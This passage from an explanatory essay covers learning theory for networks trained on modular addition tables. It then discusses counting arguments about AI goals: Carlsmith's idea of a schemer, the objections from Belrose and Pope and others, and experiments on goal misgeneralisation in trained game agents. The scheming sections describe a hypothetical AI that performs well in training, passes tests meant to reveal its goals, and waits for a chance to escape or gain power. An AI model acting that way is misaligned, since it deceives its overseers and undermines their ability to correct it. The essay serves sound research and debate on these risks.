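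The proof uses facts about addition only in the Fourier network. The counting argument works for any table, so a family of tables generalises in the same sense whenever a network with small enough weights can compute the whole table. For leads bounded by a constant, "small enough" means that their size grows more slowly than q^(5/4)/√log q. Together with the theorem on random Latin squares, this implies that almost no Latin square has such a network.

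The bound on weight size is sufficient but not necessary. Gu and colleagues report a family of Latin squares whose minimum weight norm, by a closely related measure, grows as q^(13/10), yet all of its minimum-norm solutions generalise in the limit of large q. For groups in which the order of the inputs matters, such as the rotations and reflections of a polygon, nobody has yet shown that a network with small enough weights exists.

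### What the theorem means at p = 113

The theorem describes the limit of ever larger tables and gives no useful threshold for the sizes researchers train on. Gu and colleagues suggest but don't prove that their method could handle training fractions well above (ln q)³/√q. At q = 113 this expression is about 10, but a fraction can't exceed 1. If the unknown constant in front is 1, it doesn't fall below 1 until q is about 24 million. The formula for the number of frequencies also fails at q = 113, where it gives 62 although only 56 exist. Trained networks of this size need only 23% of the table, so the proof leaves much of their success unexplained.

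The theorem's networks also differ from the trained ones. For a table with q = 113, the theorem requires 12,769 hidden neurons and 227 weights per symbol, while the trained networks had 512 neurons and 128 weights per symbol. The trained networks also had biases, but this matters less because Gu and colleagues extend the theorem to networks with biases, provided weight decay penalises them too. The proof doesn't extend to networks with more hidden layers, because its estimate of the number of error regions relies on adding up the contributions of neurons in a single layer.

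A larger gap is that nobody has proved that SGD reaches a minimum-norm solution on this task. Gu and colleagues trained for 80,000 steps and don't claim that their networks reached one. The theorem also doesn't predict when accuracy will jump during training. In their 30 runs on renamed addition tables, the midpoint of the jump ranged from 13,000 to 21,000 steps, and about 93% of the variation came from the random seed for training rather than from the table. All these tables have equivalent minimum-norm solutions, so those solutions can't explain why the delays differed.

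The assumption that training cells are chosen at random also matters. If an experimenter excludes a whole block of the table from training, an error region inside that block is certain to contain no training cells. This is consistent with the falling accuracy in the experiments with excluded blocks.

The paired split of Tian and colleagues is a milder case. It always puts (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side, so a symmetric error region has only about half as many independent chances of containing a training example. The constant c would be smaller, but the probability that the region contains no training examples would still fall exponentially with N. The same reasoning should therefore apply to very large tables with a paired split, even though the networks for p = 97 failed.

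### Networks built from sine waves

If ReLU networks have to build waves from straight pieces, a sine in each neuron should make the task easier. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) showed that two sine neurons are enough for any modulus. For sums of two numbers, the symbol for s can have a weight of 2πs/p in one neuron and 2πs/p + π/4 in the other. Each neuron adds the weights of the two inputs, so the totals are x = 2π(a + b)/p and x + π/2. Their sines are sin x and cos x, which are all that the last step of the Fourier circuit requires. Training still has to find each symbol's position on the circle.

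Huang and Li proved that in a network with a fixed number of sine neurons and no biases, every setting of the weights that fits all n training examples has an error of at most Õ(√(p/n)). The number of examples needed therefore grows only slightly faster than p. This is close to the best possible for learners that treat all the answers alike, which need a number of examples proportional to p. With 3,830 examples at p = 113, the error would be at most 17% if the hidden factors were 1, compared with 83% under the bound of Mohamadi and colleagues.

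The sine result needs no assumption about small weights, because the small number of neurons limits which functions the network can compute. With d neurons, the number of examples needed grows roughly as d × p. The proof also relies on the inputs being whole numbers of limited size. Without that limit, there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs on which the rule "is sin(ax) positive?" can produce every combination of answers, even though it has only one adjustable number, a.

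The same d × p bound holds for ReLU networks. The Fourier network of Gu and colleagues needs only about log q ReLU neurons, so the bound alone gives sine little advantage for sums of two numbers. But such a narrow ReLU network may be hard to train to fit the examples. In experiments on modular sums, Huang and Li found that sine networks reached a given accuracy with far fewer neurons than otherwise identical ReLU networks. In a small transformer, replacing the usual activation with a sine also reduced the number of examples needed.

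Huang and Li separately bound the error of wide sine networks with large margins by Õ(p/√n). This bound is useful only with more than p² examples, and therefore only for sums of more than two numbers, because the table for two numbers has just p² entries.

For longer sums, the architecture can make the right function impossible to represent. Suppose a ReLU network has no biases and adds up a list of weights for each input number, using the same list wherever that number appears. Changing the input from two 5s to three 5s multiplies every total by 1.5. Every score is then also multiplied by 1.5, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same. But the sums are 10 and 15, so the network can't get both right when p = 113. Sine networks don't have this limitation. Huang and Li trained both kinds on sums of 2 to 19 numbers and tested them on sums of up to 811. With enough training data, the sine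 networks stayed almost perfect far beyond the training lengths, while the ReLU networks did poorly even at the training lengths and soon fell to chance on longer sums.

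## What follows for counting arguments about the goals of AI systems?

A counting argument has the form "there are many more Xs than Ys, so the outcome will probably be an X." AI safety researchers have applied this reasoning to the goals of AI systems. They argue that many goals besides the one developers intended could lead a system to behave well in training, so training will probably produce an unintended goal. By the same reasoning, a network trained on part of an addition table would probably learn a wrong table.

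The best-known counting argument about AI goals concerns scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer as an AI that understands how people are training it and performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith put the probability of producing a schemer at about 25% if developers used the standard methods of the time to train a goal-directed AI that is somewhat better than humans and understands its own situation.

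Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. It will score well if it wants gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. These are fairly specific goals. A schemer could instead want to maximize paperclips, staples, or happiness over all future time. If good performance in training is an effective way to gain power, any such goal gives the AI a reason to collect coins for now. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the AIs that score well.

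This version already accounts for some of the effect of training. Training rules out most AIs, much as people building a car rule out most arrangements of its parts. The argument counts only the AIs that get a high reward, just as the count for modular addition includes only the functions that fit the training cells.

### Strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of using this count. The strict version concludes directly that training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith doesn't rely on it, because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce each AI that scores well.

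An analogy shows the problem with counting arguments. Bob ate out in a city that has only Chinese and Mexican restaurants, with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If he was equally likely to visit each restaurant, the probability that he ate Chinese food is 10/11, or about 91%. If he was equally likely to choose each cuisine, it is 1/2. If he much prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters.

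Even an enormous ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals might not be decisive. Carlsmith imagines a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome this ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

But this works only if the steps remove schemers faster than non-schemers. The uniform learner, for example, stays at chance no matter how many functions the training cells eliminate. Schemers and non-schemers both score well by assumption, so some other difference has to separate them. Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra reasoning that scheming requires. A schemer has to work out how good performance serves its distant goal and watch for chances to escape, and this extra work may make it worse at its tasks.

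In the more cautious hazy version, there seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids it. The count makes scheming more plausible without determining its probability. Carlsmith wouldn't use similar reasoning to give significant weight to the possibility that an AI performs well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that requires one particular goal.

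Carlsmith calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal" but finds it more persuasive than the strict one. He worries in a footnote that some of its appeal to him may come from working among people who already take scheming seriously.

### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict severe overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. On this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so training should nearly always produce one.

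Their example is ordinary addition of four-digit numbers, which has 100 million input pairs and 19,999 possible sums. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit a training set of 992 problems. The share of these functions that get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard software to compute, but networks trained on these problems do generalise.

As with modular addition, networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. To find some, Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did about as well as chance on new data, where ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy.

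This is a strong objection to the strict version, because it shows that a property can be far more common among the candidates and still be rare among trained networks. Belrose and Pope think it also defeats the hazy version, since one could also say there are "lots of ways" to overfit. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

The objection doesn't provide enough support for that figure, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is improbable. To show that, Belrose and Pope would need evidence that training disfavours schemers, and they briefly offer some. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could now escape. But this tendency isn't absolute, since networks also learn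 addition tables, in which changing either input always changes the answer.

### Indifference and Bertrand's paradox

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them. They argue that it works for dice only because people make dice to be fair. In other cases, the answer can depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

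Bertrand's paradox is the classic example. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle. Then draw a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are three reasonable answers:

- **1/3:** Pick both endpoints at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first endpoint. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side if its second endpoint is on the arc opposite the first.
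- **1/2:** Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre.
- **1/4:** Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint is inside a circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

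Each method spreads probability evenly, but over different things. "At random" doesn't specify a method, so the question has no single answer until someone says how to draw the chord.

In 2026, a critic of counting arguments argued that a class of goals can look large or small depending on how one describes the possible AIs. The critic compared describing a complex system only by its goal to drawing the Earth on a flat map. On a Mercator map, for example, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa.

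An opponent replied that goals friendly to humans make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any description, unless one deliberately builds in information that favours them. The critic answered that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. They therefore disagree about whether training similarly favours friendly goals, which counting can't settle.

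Naive indifference also rules out learning from experience, as Carnap objected. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in which every way of colouring the world's ravens is equally likely. Even with only two possible colours, the probability that all ravens are black, given those seen so far, is below 10⁻²⁷⁰.

But rejecting indifference altogether is also hard. In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith imagines that one of a town's 1,000 people committed a murder, and asks how likely a particular resident is to be the murderer if we know nothing else. An answer of about one in a thousand seems reasonable, even though nobody picked the murderer by a fair lottery. Critics of the counting argument need to explain why spreading probability evenly seems reasonable here but not for goals.

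The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to the most fundamental variables, those that explain the others. On this view, if an AI had a separate "goal slot" that drove the rest of its behaviour, one could assign equal probability to its possible goals but not to its possible outputs. The counting argument about goals might then survive even though the one about overfitting fails.

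Belrose and Pope reject this response because they see a goal as a summary of an AI's behaviour. They add that training a whole network for one task usually works better than combining separate, reusable modules. Carlsmith replies that people buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and that an AI that plans in the same way would have goals that are more than a summary of its behaviour.

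### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has presented versions of the counting argument, agrees that counting functions is a mistake. Hubinger thinks the count should instead cover weight settings or programs, and that such a count correctly predicts that networks generalise.

This argument from spare bits also explains simplicity bias. If the training data are points on a straight line, the shortest program for the line has more room for comments that do nothing than a program that memorises the points.

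The post *notes on occam via solomonoff vs hierarchical bayes* points out that giving equal probability to all programs of a given length yields Solomonoff's prior, which favors short programs, as that length grows without limit.

In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes applies this to goals. A program with the intended goal has to specify it, for example with the text "the goal is helpfulness". A shorter program could contain only "the goal is" and use whatever random bits come next in memory, which would almost certainly not specify the intended goal. The count would then predict both that networks generalise and that AIs have unintended goals.

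Byrnes also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could have almost any goal and still give the right answers in training, because scheming would serve that goal. This assumes the AI is already good at long-term planning and deception, which a random program almost never is. Byrnes accepts that a bias towards fast computation would make scheming less likely, but thinks the effect might be tiny.

Carlsmith expects the advantage of a simpler goal to be small. Both schemers and non-schemers need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so a schemer can be simpler only in how it uses these concepts to set its goal. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning a schemer must do substantially outweighs this advantage.

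Counting programs or weights avoids the parody about overfitting, but so far it hasn't produced a probability of scheming. Nobody has counted the weight settings that would make an AI a schemer, and Hubinger acknowledges that we don't understand the space of weights well enough to count them. Counting programs instead is unreliable, because a function can have a short formula but a tiny prior probability in a network, as the sum does.

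An exact count of weight settings might not be enough to predict what gradient descent learns either. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements for modular addition, volume correctly predicted where training ended but not the earlier memorising plateau.

### Does the success of ordinary training carry over to goals?

Some defenders of the counting argument say it was once reasonable to expect overfitting. Networks generalise today partly because people spent years finding methods that work. Nobody has yet done the same to prevent scheming, so the first attempts to train very capable AIs could still go wrong.

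The history of modular addition gives this reply some support, because researchers discovered grokking by accident and it often depends on weight decay and enough training cells. But nobody designed the Fourier circuit; the researchers chose general training methods, and gradient descent produced it.

Trial and error would also be harder with schemers. A researcher can detect memorisation by checking the held-out cells, but a schemer would try to pass any test meant to reveal its goals.

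Held-out cells are random entries from the same table as the training cells, but an AI's goals matter most in situations unlike its training, such as a real opportunity to take power. A schemer could do perfectly on new examples of its training tasks, so networks' ability to generalise to such examples doesn't rule out scheming.

The experiments with excluded regions of the table showed that networks can fail even at addition when the missing cells differ systematically from the training cells.

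In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith puts Bob in a new city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. A hazy counting argument would have favoured a cinema, but we learn that Bob played golf. This tells us little about where he ate, and Carlsmith would still give a Chinese restaurant a high probability.

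Carlsmith argues that the absence of overfitting is evidence against scheming only if someone can identify what training favours and show that schemers lack it. One candidate is simplicity, but some people argue that schemers can have simpler goals. Belrose and Pope respond that a uniform prior is never a safe default, and that the more complicated the process that produces goals, the less reason there is to assume one.

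Results from networks trained on modular addition refute the general rule that training probably produces whichever kind of function is most numerous among those that fit the training data. But they don't show which goals training favours, because these networks have no goals and no knowledge of being trained.

Success also depends on the rule, since networks learned a + b but not a³ + ab² + b. Applying these results to AI goals would require knowing which of these rules the intended goal resembles, and experiments with addition tables can't determine that.

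### What goals have trained agents learned?

Experiments with simple video games bear more directly on the goals of AI systems. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied what they call goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

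In their best-known experiment, agents learned to play CoinRun, a game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the agents had learned to go right.

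They then trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar experiment in which the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training. Those agents also learned to find coins in the rest of the level.

Rewarding agents for getting coins in CoinRun didn't ensure that they would pursue coins, so good performance in training doesn't guarantee the intended goal. But counting the goals that fit the training data doesn't predict the results either. Even with 2% of the levels randomised, countless strange goals still fit, such as pursuing the coin only in levels that look like the randomised ones. The agents learned one of two simple goals rather than any of these, and a little extra data was enough to change which one they learned.

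More varied training doesn't always help so quickly. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to reach cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a small region around that corner during training, the agents still tended to go to the corner. They stopped relying on location only when the region was quite large.

An agent can also come to value something that was only a means to its reward. In one game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. When keys were plentiful instead of scarce as in training, the agents often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless.

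*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested several training methods on similar games and varied how often the training levels distinguished the intended goal from a substitute. Agents that failed at the intended goal were still skilled enough to pursue the substitute, which had never been a training reward.

None of this is evidence of scheming. These agents are too simple to reason about their own training, and they showed their unintended goals as soon as the researchers changed the levels. A schemer would keep behaving well until it saw an opportunity to gain power.

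Experiments can measure which goals training favours. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black diamond. Some agents had one target throughout, and others switched to a second target halfway through training. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects with colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

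Training did not determine these choices, so an agent could in principle have chosen one object from each pair in 2²⁷⁶ (about 10⁸³) different ways. Only about 6 × 10²³ of these follow a consistent ranking of the 24 objects. Yet when Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of the pairs, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. If the agents had chosen a favourite in each pair by tossing a coin, the scores would have been right half the time.

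The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. Agents trained on one target and then another still had a preference for features of the first. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing their order could significantly change the final preferences.

The features that matter most can differ between experiments. Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour influenced it more than shape.

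Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training targets. The model tracks a few numbers for how much the agent values different features, and updates them at each stage according to what would earn more reward. It predicted the agents' choices well, even for kinds of training sequence that they had not used to fit it.
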